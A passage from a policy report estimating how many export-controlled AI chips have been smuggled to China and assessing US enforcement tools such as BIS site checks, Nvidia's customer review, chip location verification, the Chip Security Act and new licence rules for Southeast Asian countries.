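CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives the 2024 range more loosely, as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Aqib Zakaria used the CNAS median for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Epoch took its ranges for Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. ChinaTalk and Epoch also rely on the Super Micro indictment and on a Financial Times report that smugglers moved at least $1 billion of chips in about three months of 2025.

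The three estimates are therefore not independent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. News of the Super Micro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers were moving newer chips. It estimates that the number of chips smuggled rose by about two thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

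Trade statistics provide a more independent check, because using them doesn't require guessing how many smugglers get caught. A server sent from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would buy servers with about 90,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may not come from smuggling, since countries treat goods passing through free trade zones differently, and some of the servers may have had no AI chips.

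SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware calculated that this could mean 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. That would be between 2.1 and 3.8 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch's interval.

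The conversion counts only the power the chips draw. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, at about 10 kilowatts for eight H100s or 14 kilowatts for eight B200s, the total falls to between 1.2 and 2.1 million. The estimate dates from November 2026, so it may include most of a year that Epoch's estimate does not.

### Which products and which routes

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list. In both, a large buyer in Southeast Asia allegedly obtained servers through normal commercial channels. The other ten cases range from 10,000 H100s in the Aperia case to six A100s that a college student handled. Every product on the list is a data-centre chip.

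Epoch's list could hardly have included laptops and gaming cards, so their absence from it does not show that they are unimportant. Taking an exempt gaming laptop to China breaks no rule, so it leads to no indictment, and reporters looking for smuggled chips ask about H100s. Matching the computing power in the two big cases would take about 1.1 million top gaming laptops. That is less than 3 per cent of the personal computers sold in China in a year, so ordinary sales could include that many without anyone noticing.

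Some of the trade records mention Nvidia's AD102, a chip used in gaming cards. C4ADS traced shipments of it through Southeast Asia, along with A100s and H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia uses the AD102 in the RTX 4090, but also in workstation and data-centre cards, so the chip's name does not show which product was shipped.

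Prices are stronger evidence about demand than the absence of laptops from a list of prosecutions. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At double the price, an H100 with its share of the server costs about $70,000, or $4.40 per unit of TPP. A $4,000 gaming laptop, which anyone in China can buy openly, costs about $1.10 per unit. Buyers who pay four times as much for the same raw computing power evidently do not consider laptops a good substitute, at least for the work they want to do. This evidence would become weaker if smuggled servers got much more expensive.

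### Legal chips and rented chips

Licensed sales to China could have exceeded smuggling. BIS approved the export of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AI chips requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals, from December 2025 to May 2026, were for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both chips have at least the raw computing power of an H100, so full delivery would have exceeded Epoch's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

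Very few of the approved chips arrived in China. By May about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China. An estimate of China's stock that included all the approved chips would therefore be far too high.

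| Source of computing power | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

These are ChinaTalk's figures from April 2026, and they add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. By this count, smuggled chips provide a quarter of the computing power inside China, or 16 per cent of the total once rented chips are included. A companion ChinaTalk article by Nick Corvino reached the same total by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI companies need. It put the minimum at 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that the stock of chips is busy 20 per cent of the time. Assuming 40 per cent would have given a total of 1.4 million, so the match is weak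 evidence that either total is right.

The figure for Chinese companies may include many Huawei chips made with dies that front companies obtained from TSMC, which is another way to evade the controls. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, from 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. The 910C has two dies, so these chips need about 1.9 million dies in total. TSMC reportedly made more than two million for the front companies, enough for all of the chips before losses in packaging. Huawei also gets dies from Chinese factories, so the share of its chips that use TSMC dies is unknown, but an estimate of smuggled Nvidia hardware would not include any of them.

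Huawei has become China's largest source of AI computing power by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, whose figures exclude smuggled and rented chips. But Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Rented chips are even harder to count than smuggled ones, because cloud companies do not publish their customers' nationalities. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the compute available for commercial rent after the leading American labs have taken their share. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks it is probably closer to the truth.

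A November update, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in the April estimate. They provide about a third (roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents) of the country's computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The article also cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for six leading models. The labs could only have rented or smuggled the chips, but it is impossible to tell which from the models.

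### Nvidia's "drop in the bucket"

After a security firm found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in China Telecom's network, Nvidia put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases." It called the amount "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

Nvidia's percentage may be consistent with Epoch's estimate. Nvidia counts what has come up in court, apparently as a share of the chips it sells worldwide, while Epoch adds press investigations and an allowance for undiscovered schemes. Epoch's 660,000 is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. But the controls are meant to limit what China has, and 3 per cent of the world's supply can be a third of China's, which makes the comparison with China's own computing power much harder to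 defend. Even the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list, before any allowance for undetected cases, would be about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that AI servers are too big to smuggle. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* contrasts this with a Taiwanese case in which the defendants allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers to move 74 servers. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that a complete rack of 72 Blackwell chips was found in Shanghai, and that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed it had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer.

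### Whether tighter checks have reduced supply

Chinese companies are short of computing power, and Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* (May 2026) says this is holding back Chinese AI. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese industry. But demand for AI chips has grown so fast that there could be a shortage even if smugglers were delivering as many as before. The price of five-year-old A100 servers has tripled to as much as $82,000, which Tom's Hardware attributes to demand.

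Seizures have been too small to explain a shortage. By October, Malaysian customs had linked one suspected network to seizures worth just over $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade figures for the previous two years. Seizures and arrests may still deter other smugglers, but nobody has published an estimate of smuggling in 2026 that would show whether they do.

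The new licence requirements may do more, because they affect shipments before the servers leave the factory. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If the pause lasts, it will cut off the main known source of smuggled servers, along with a much larger legitimate trade.

Rental prices provide some early evidence that Chinese customers may be losing access to chips outside China. The price of an hour on a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute compiles the index, said that Asian data centres which had counted on Chinese tenants were trying to find American ones. But the fall was modest and began in October, before the new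 rule, and the price was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

Buyers can also switch between sources. Smuggling became more attractive when Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, and demand for smuggled chips appeared to drop when it lifted the restriction in July. Tom's Hardware reports that the current crackdown has led some users to convert gaming cards for AI work. China could therefore lose less than a fall in server smuggling suggests, if buyers replace some of the servers with weaker chips.

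The best test of whether the checks work would be to compare the price of the same server in Shenzhen and Singapore. Effective checks would widen the gap between the two prices, while rising demand would raise both. Epoch's list gives both purchase and resale prices for two deals. In one, chips bought for $50 million resold for $103 million, and in the other, chips bought for $180 million resold for $230 million. Both deals predate the 2026 measures, so they are only a baseline.

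## What enforcement can check

In the 2024 fiscal year, American companies sent about 1.8 million shipments to China and Hong Kong, and BIS selected 174 of them, about one in 10,000, for a visit to the buyer. Most of the others were ordinary goods that needed no licence. BIS has to find the illegal shipments among them with a small staff and a lot of help from the companies it regulates.

### BIS's staff and its visits

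The head of BIS told a House committee in July that the agency's enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal year 2026, with 25 officials working overseas (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The whole agency had $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Kessler said his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked Congress for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials abroad.

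The overseas staff had already grown from the 12 officers that Axios (2025) reported for June 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 "end-use checks" in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. In these checks, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine or whether it still has the goods. Overseas officers did about 88 per cent of them. If there were 12 officers all year, each did about 135 checks on average, on all kinds of goods.

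Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so licensing officers evidently judge most buyers from documents and intelligence, without a visit.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It found 99 still open in BIS's records, including 23 planned visits that nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list that BIS uses to screen later sales. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

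A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), looked at the controls on Russia. Staff searched millions of shipping records with spreadsheets to choose whom to visit. One looked back 12 months and another five years, and none did a risk assessment. The audit also found that a case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close.

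BIS's overseas staff has roughly doubled, but more visits won't help much if nobody acts on the results. Better record-keeping would cost far less than 370 new positions. BIS accepted both recommendations of the China audit, but it has had no long-term workforce plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

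Other people can check parts of a shipment that BIS cannot:

| Who | What they can check | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licensing officers | The parties, product and use named in an application | Sales for which nobody applies |
| BIS agents in the United States | Emails, bank records and warehouses, with legal authority | Evidence held abroad |
| Overseas control officers | Machines at the buyer's site | What happens after they leave |
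| Customs officers | Declarations and boxes at the border | The chip inside a closed machine |
| Chip and server makers | Orders, serial numbers and repair requests | Later resales |
| Data-centre operators | Which machines are running, and who pays for them | Who is behind a tenant |

### Why finished products are harder to police

Customs services classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. Its codes describe the type of machine, so a server with eight H100s can have the same code, 8471.50, as an ordinary office server. Laptops fall under 8471.30 whatever graphics chip they contain. A circuit board carrying an H100 can be shipped under 8473.30, which also covers memory modules and other computer parts. American export declarations give the ECCN as well, but the paperwork for a later flight from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong may not.

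Customs officers can look for shipments with an unusually high declared value for their weight. An H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and costs around $281,000, or roughly $2,200 a kilogram, several times as much as a typical office server. This check only works if the shipper declares the true value. It would not work for laptops, because a laptop with an exempt chip would weigh and cost about the same as one with a slightly faster, controlled chip.

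A few large companies assemble most AI servers, but thousands of shops sell laptops, and many owners later resell them. If BIS controlled laptops, a second-hand sale within a foreign country could count as an in-country transfer, and few private sellers would realise this.

Owners can take apart and rebuild both kinds of product. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen firms in Shenzhen specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, including banned models. Once a server has been repaired a few times, inspectors may learn little about the boards inside from the serial number on its case.

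Inspecting laptops would also take far more visits than inspecting servers. The 32 racks of Nvidia servers that the Indonesian company Indosat bought for a single data centre have a combined TPP of about 83 million. The table shows how many top gaming laptops (TPP of 3,650 each) or ordinary AI PCs (960 each) would match that.

| | Indosat's racks | Gaming laptops | Ordinary AI PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
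| Machines needed for 83 million TPP | 32 | 22,700 | 86,500 |
| Visits needed if each laptop has a different owner | 1 | 22,700 | 86,500 |
| Visits per million TPP | 0.012 | 274 | 1,042 |

If BIS used all 1,840 of a year's checks on gaming laptops, with one owner's laptop per check, it would cover about 6.7 million TPP, or 8 per cent of the TPP in Indosat's data centre.

BIS would look for companies that had gathered thousands of laptops in one building. Checking each company might take only one visit, but BIS would first have to find them among the buyers of about 40 million personal computers a year in China.

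Sampling also works much better in a data centre. Suppose a tenth of the servers are missing. An inspector who picks 30 at random from the delivery records and asks to see them has a

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

chance of discovering that at least one is gone. Checking 30 laptops could mean going to 30 addresses, and a missing one would prove little, because people sell and lose laptops all the time.

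### Nvidia's list of approved customers

Sellers can refuse a suspicious customer before anything ships. In 2026 Nvidia reportedly drew up a list of Asian customers that had passed a stricter review, and more than half of its previous customers in the region were left off it. Soha, a Vietnamese news site relaying the Financial Times, says Nvidia's staff now visit data centres, verify contracts and interview end users, with oversight from the Commerce Department. Rejected companies can fix the problems and apply again.

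Such a review would have had a good chance of stopping Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, which allegedly relied on false leases, but it would not have stopped Alan Hao Hsu, who bought his chips as a Texas company. Nvidia also sells many of its chips to server makers, so the list depends on those companies refusing the same customers. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

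Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed is less reassuring. Its general counsel put the Singapore company on a no-sale list in June 2025, after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections of shipments. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 17 months later. In November 2025, five months after the no-sale decision, Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He told the committee that he did not remember when he had learned of the no-sale decision, and that Nvidia still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

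In November 2026, Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which show roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count. Huang also testified that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

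A company can act faster than BIS, but outsiders cannot judge how well its private list works. If the law required chip makers to tell BIS whenever a customer refused an inspection, the agency could decide for itself whether the refusal mattered.

### Visits after delivery

Of 502 on-site checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal year 2023, 36 found signs of a violation and officers could not complete another 65. Together these make up a fifth of the total, but BIS chose the buyers it checked because it considered them risky.

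The main weakness of site visits is that BIS staff notify foreign governments or companies in advance. In China, the Ministry of Commerce also has to agree to the visit. The people behind Company-1 allegedly had time to prepare dummy servers for both Super Micro's auditors and the Commerce Department.

An inspector could defeat this trick by having the servers switched on. Each genuine chip can sign a random number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the maker can match the signature to a chip it sold. A dummy has no key, so it can't produce a valid signature. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's monitoring software offers such cryptographic checks for the company's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software also works with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but without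 those checks.

Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips are that day. Their owner could ship them to China the following week, so officials would have to return without warning or use some form of continuous monitoring.

### Penalties and rewards for informants

BIS says penalties for export violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million, the most the law allowed. The maximum civil penalty is generally twice the value of the transaction.

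Even penalties of that size may not deter someone who expects to avoid detection. In one deal on Epoch's list, chips bought for $50 million resold for $103 million, a gain of $53 million before expenses. Suppose the smuggler has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, which is Epoch's central estimate for the share of smuggling that comes to light, and would then pay the maximum:

0.25 × 2 × $103 million ≈ $52 million.

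The expected penalty is slightly less than the gain. With a 40 per cent chance of being penalised, it would be $82 million, and the deal would no longer make sense. The threat of up to 20 years in prison also deters people within reach of American courts. But a shell company in Malaysia may have no money left by the time BIS finishes a four-year investigation. Fines therefore work best against large suppliers, which have assets and a reputation to lose.

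The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants to make detection more likely. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, from the Indian news site Mangalorean, people whose original information leads to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The bill would also protect them from retaliation and require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but it still needs House approval.

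Many people could have reported the known schemes, including the workers who repacked Company-1's servers. An anonymous tip started Singapore's fraud investigation. An informant would receive between $25 million and $76 million from a penalty as large as Applied Materials', but nothing for turning in a front company that can't pay its fine. BIS would also need more people to follow up the reports, because its enforcement staff already have too many leads.

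### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification is a technical way to estimate where a chip is after delivery. One method measures how quickly the chip answers a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 kilometres.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and the chip signs and returns it within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. That is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, but a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A chip's owner can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so the chip can appear farther away than it is, but not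 closer.

Cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay, which makes the estimate less precise. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that early versions are accurate to a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which side of the border it is on in northern Vietnam, where Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China.

The signature matters as much as the timing, because a smuggler who could copy the chip's secret key to an ordinary computer near the trusted server could have that computer answer in the chip's place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. A missing reply does not prove diversion, since the chip may be broken, in storage or on a secure network. The institute's working group therefore regards location verification mainly as a way to decide which sites to inspect.

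Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, runs on the customer's servers and can't disable a chip. It was optional at first, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators with something to hide could decline. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs (Megaspeed alone imported more chips than that), and that Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who refuse.

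Compulsory monitoring might have exposed the Super Micro scheme within days, months before the auditors visited, because the servers would have either responded from China or stopped responding. But Company-1 claimed to be buying servers for its own use, so a rule for neoclouds might not have applied to it. Location checks also don't stop a Chinese customer from renting chips that are in a permitted location.

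### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether exported products have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which allows software, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", so companies could comply without location technology. Rehman objects that the text does not require inspections to be random, so owners would have time to move equipment before auditors arrive. The alleged use of dummy servers supports her point.

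ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the House committee's version of the bill accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms and lets the Commerce Department's secretary waive parts of the rules. The Senate version was stricter. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, it would have required built-in location verification within 180 days and a study of further measures, such as protection against tampering.

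The bill is now part of the annual defence package. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reports that the last lawmaker who had to approve the bill did so on 3 December 2026. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has done every year for decades, and the president has to sign it. Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which sounds closer to the House version.

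The bill applies to products as well as bare chips. As introduced in May 2025, it covered chips under export-control entries 3A090 and 3A001.z and computers under 4A090 and 4A003.z. Servers under those entries would need a security mechanism, but exempt gaming laptops would not. The RTX 5090 desktop card would also need one, although exporters can often send it to China without a licence.

If the final text keeps this definition, the Act will make any later extension of the control list more expensive, though it will not extend the list itself. If BIS brought laptops under 4A090, their makers would have to provide a security mechanism for every laptop sold abroad, including in countries where no licence is needed.

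### Security, trust and back doors

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia has since required foreign neoclouds to use tracking software, so it is no longer convincing to claim that tracking is infeasible for newer chips. This doesn't show whether tracking would work against determined smugglers.

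A more serious objection, made by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that location features could create security vulnerabilities in the systems the chips power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, and that adding location would require little technical change. Both claims can be true, since even a small change may give attackers something new to exploit.

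Nvidia responds that its software is open source, only reads data, and is installed by the customer. These features should reassure honest operators, but they also make it easier for dishonest ones to remove or alter the software. Moving the function into the chip would make it harder to remove, but customers could not inspect it and would have to trust Nvidia's description of what it does.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors or kill switches. Chinese officials have an interest in promoting domestic chips, but their concern has some basis, because American law might require the chips to report their location. The United States already restricts most sales of advanced chips to China, so the greater commercial risk is that buyers in Europe or the Gulf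 start to share that concern.

Supporters expect location verification to increase sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS could approve more exports if it could verify where they ended up. Three companies backing the bill made a similar argument in a letter to congressional leaders, and acknowledged that they develop location technology and would benefit, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC News report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Fleet Intelligence is free for data-centre operators, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), but they still have to install and maintain it.

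### A longer list or stronger checks

BIS can add products to the control list much faster than it can hire people to check them, but a longer list would still give it legal powers it lacks today. For example, if an informant reported a warehouse in Malaysia with 3,300 gaming laptops, BIS would usually have no violation to investigate, because the laptops are exempt. If they were controlled, its agents could investigate the supplier and ask local authorities for help, even if BIS inspected no other laptops.

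Officers sent to a warehouse of laptops are unavailable for other work, and the audits suggest that BIS already struggles to follow up the visits it makes. The laptops would have about a seventh of the computing power in Indosat's data centre. The high prices of smuggled servers also suggest that most of the valuable trade is in products already on the control list.

BIS has not shown how much it could achieve by enforcing the existing list better. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the November rule for adding licence requirements without comparing them with better enforcement.

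The best evidence for strong checks on a short list is what followed Nvidia's customer review. The Financial Times' sources said the review had caused a severe shortage of AI chips in China, though Beijing's reluctance to approve H200 imports probably contributed. One Chinese technology executive said suppliers had sold out of even low-end chips that nobody had wanted before. This demand for low-end chips also supports a longer list, because buyers who settle for weaker chips can use exempt gaming cards, and exporters do not have to notify BIS of those sales.

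## Allies and transit countries

TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes beside them. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble servers in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. Many of these servers pass through Singapore or Malaysia, or stay in the region and serve customers in China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that about 75 per cent of China's overseas AI computing would be in Southeast Asia by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

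BIS can require a licence at each of these steps, but it has only about 25 officials abroad and no power to search a warehouse in Johor. It relies on Malaysian officers to open the boxes there and on Singapore's police to ask for a Singaporean company's bank records. If BIS controlled more kinds of product, it would need more of this help.

### The licence requirement for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send controlled AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). He can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

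BIS reviews these applications case by case. A&O Shearman report a presumption of approval for most other countries that need a licence but are not under an arms embargo. Saudi Arabia is one of these countries, so the formal review policy is now more favourable to a Saudi buyer than to a Singaporean one.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has its own arrangement, which Holland & Knight describe as a licence requirement with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. A&O Shearman trace it to a separate rule of July 2026 and say that any remaining applications get a presumption of approval. The UAE once worried the US government for much the same reasons as the five countries do now. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Other governments may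 reasonably conclude that they can negotiate better terms.

A buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States needs no licence, as long as the exporter reports the shipments every month. Amazon can equip a data centre in São Paulo with chips while its Brazilian competitor waits for a licence. One argument for this exclusion is that BIS can investigate an American parent at home, but a US headquarters is weak evidence of honesty. Alan Hao Hsu bought his chips through a long-inactive Texas company, and a foreign subsidiary of a company like that might have qualified for the exclusion.

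BIS also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a downgrade of the country's export control status. A country that declines to cooperate could therefore lose trade unrelated to AI.

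### How the five governments responded

| Country | Its own export controls | Response in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | An established system | Offered to help with American checks and began talks on trusted access |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010, with a permit for AI chips since July 2025 | Told data centres to comply and asked Washington for clarification |
| Thailand | A framework not yet fully in force | Promised to scrutinise data centres and act against reexports |
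| Indonesia | Customs and sector laws, but no dedicated system | Asked data centres to check their customers and proposed talks |
| Brazil | A 1995 law on sensitive goods | Set up a ministerial task force to measure the effects |

The Southeast Asian entries in the second column largely follow *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

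No government on the list has announced that it will resist. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the American rules would give investors "clear direction". He also said he had received no evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centres had reexported chips (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Malaysian customs has seized smuggled servers, but the ones at Kuala Lumpur airport were in transit and had no known connection to a data centre, so his statement could still be true.

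Indonesia's response was cooler. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the country's use of AI chips broke no international law and described Indonesia as a nonaligned friend of the United States, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). Ten days later she announced a common position for all ministries, stronger checks on data-centre customers and their workloads, and talks with Washington. *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reports that the talks are meant to keep chips available to Indonesian companies that follow the rules.

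Brazil's inclusion on the US list is the hardest to explain by smuggling, since the best-known cases run through Southeast Asia. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that the American government cited the rapid growth of Brazilian data centres and Huawei's cloud business there, but did not accuse Brazil of deliberate diversion. The Brazilian government stressed that the rule was not a ban. ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complained that exempting American subsidiaries created unequal competition, and warned that universities could also be affected.

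The resentment is easier to find in the press. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) warned that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in a contest it has little influence over. It noted that President Trump had also threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, which would hurt the only buyers exempt from the licence requirement. In Brazil, Antonelli's *Entre Washington e Pequim* (2026) accepted that the security concern was serious but objected that a foreign power would now have a say in Brazil's infrastructure decisions.

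The economic damage is uncertain. Thailand's central bank expected a limited effect, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). About a week later, a manager at a Chinese construction company told Taiwan's Central News Agency that some potential clients in Thailand had paused their projects, and that some data-centre owners wanted to sell but might find no buyers without chips. The Thai head of Telehouse, a Japanese operator, expected no direct effect. The two companies probably serve different customers, and the Chinese company said that Chinese clients had driven much of Thailand's recent growth.

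The governments' politeness is weak evidence that they support the rule. BIS considers a country's cooperation when it decides on licences, so a minister who wants chips for local companies has good reason to sound helpful. The politeness does show that American pressure works as long as these countries badly want the product.

### What partners enforce under their own laws

Malaysia has come closest to writing its own chip control. Since 14 July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country, as Mondaq's *Post-Recission* explains. The requirement relies on a catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act, which covers goods that are not on the ordinary control list. The phrase "US origin" is ambiguous because TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Officials presumably mean chips from American companies, but a defendant could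 argue that a chip made in Taiwan has Taiwanese origin.

The permit requirement also doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia. Mondaq describes a Chinese company whose engineers brought 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centres, intending to take the finished models home. Nobody needed a permit because no hardware left the country.

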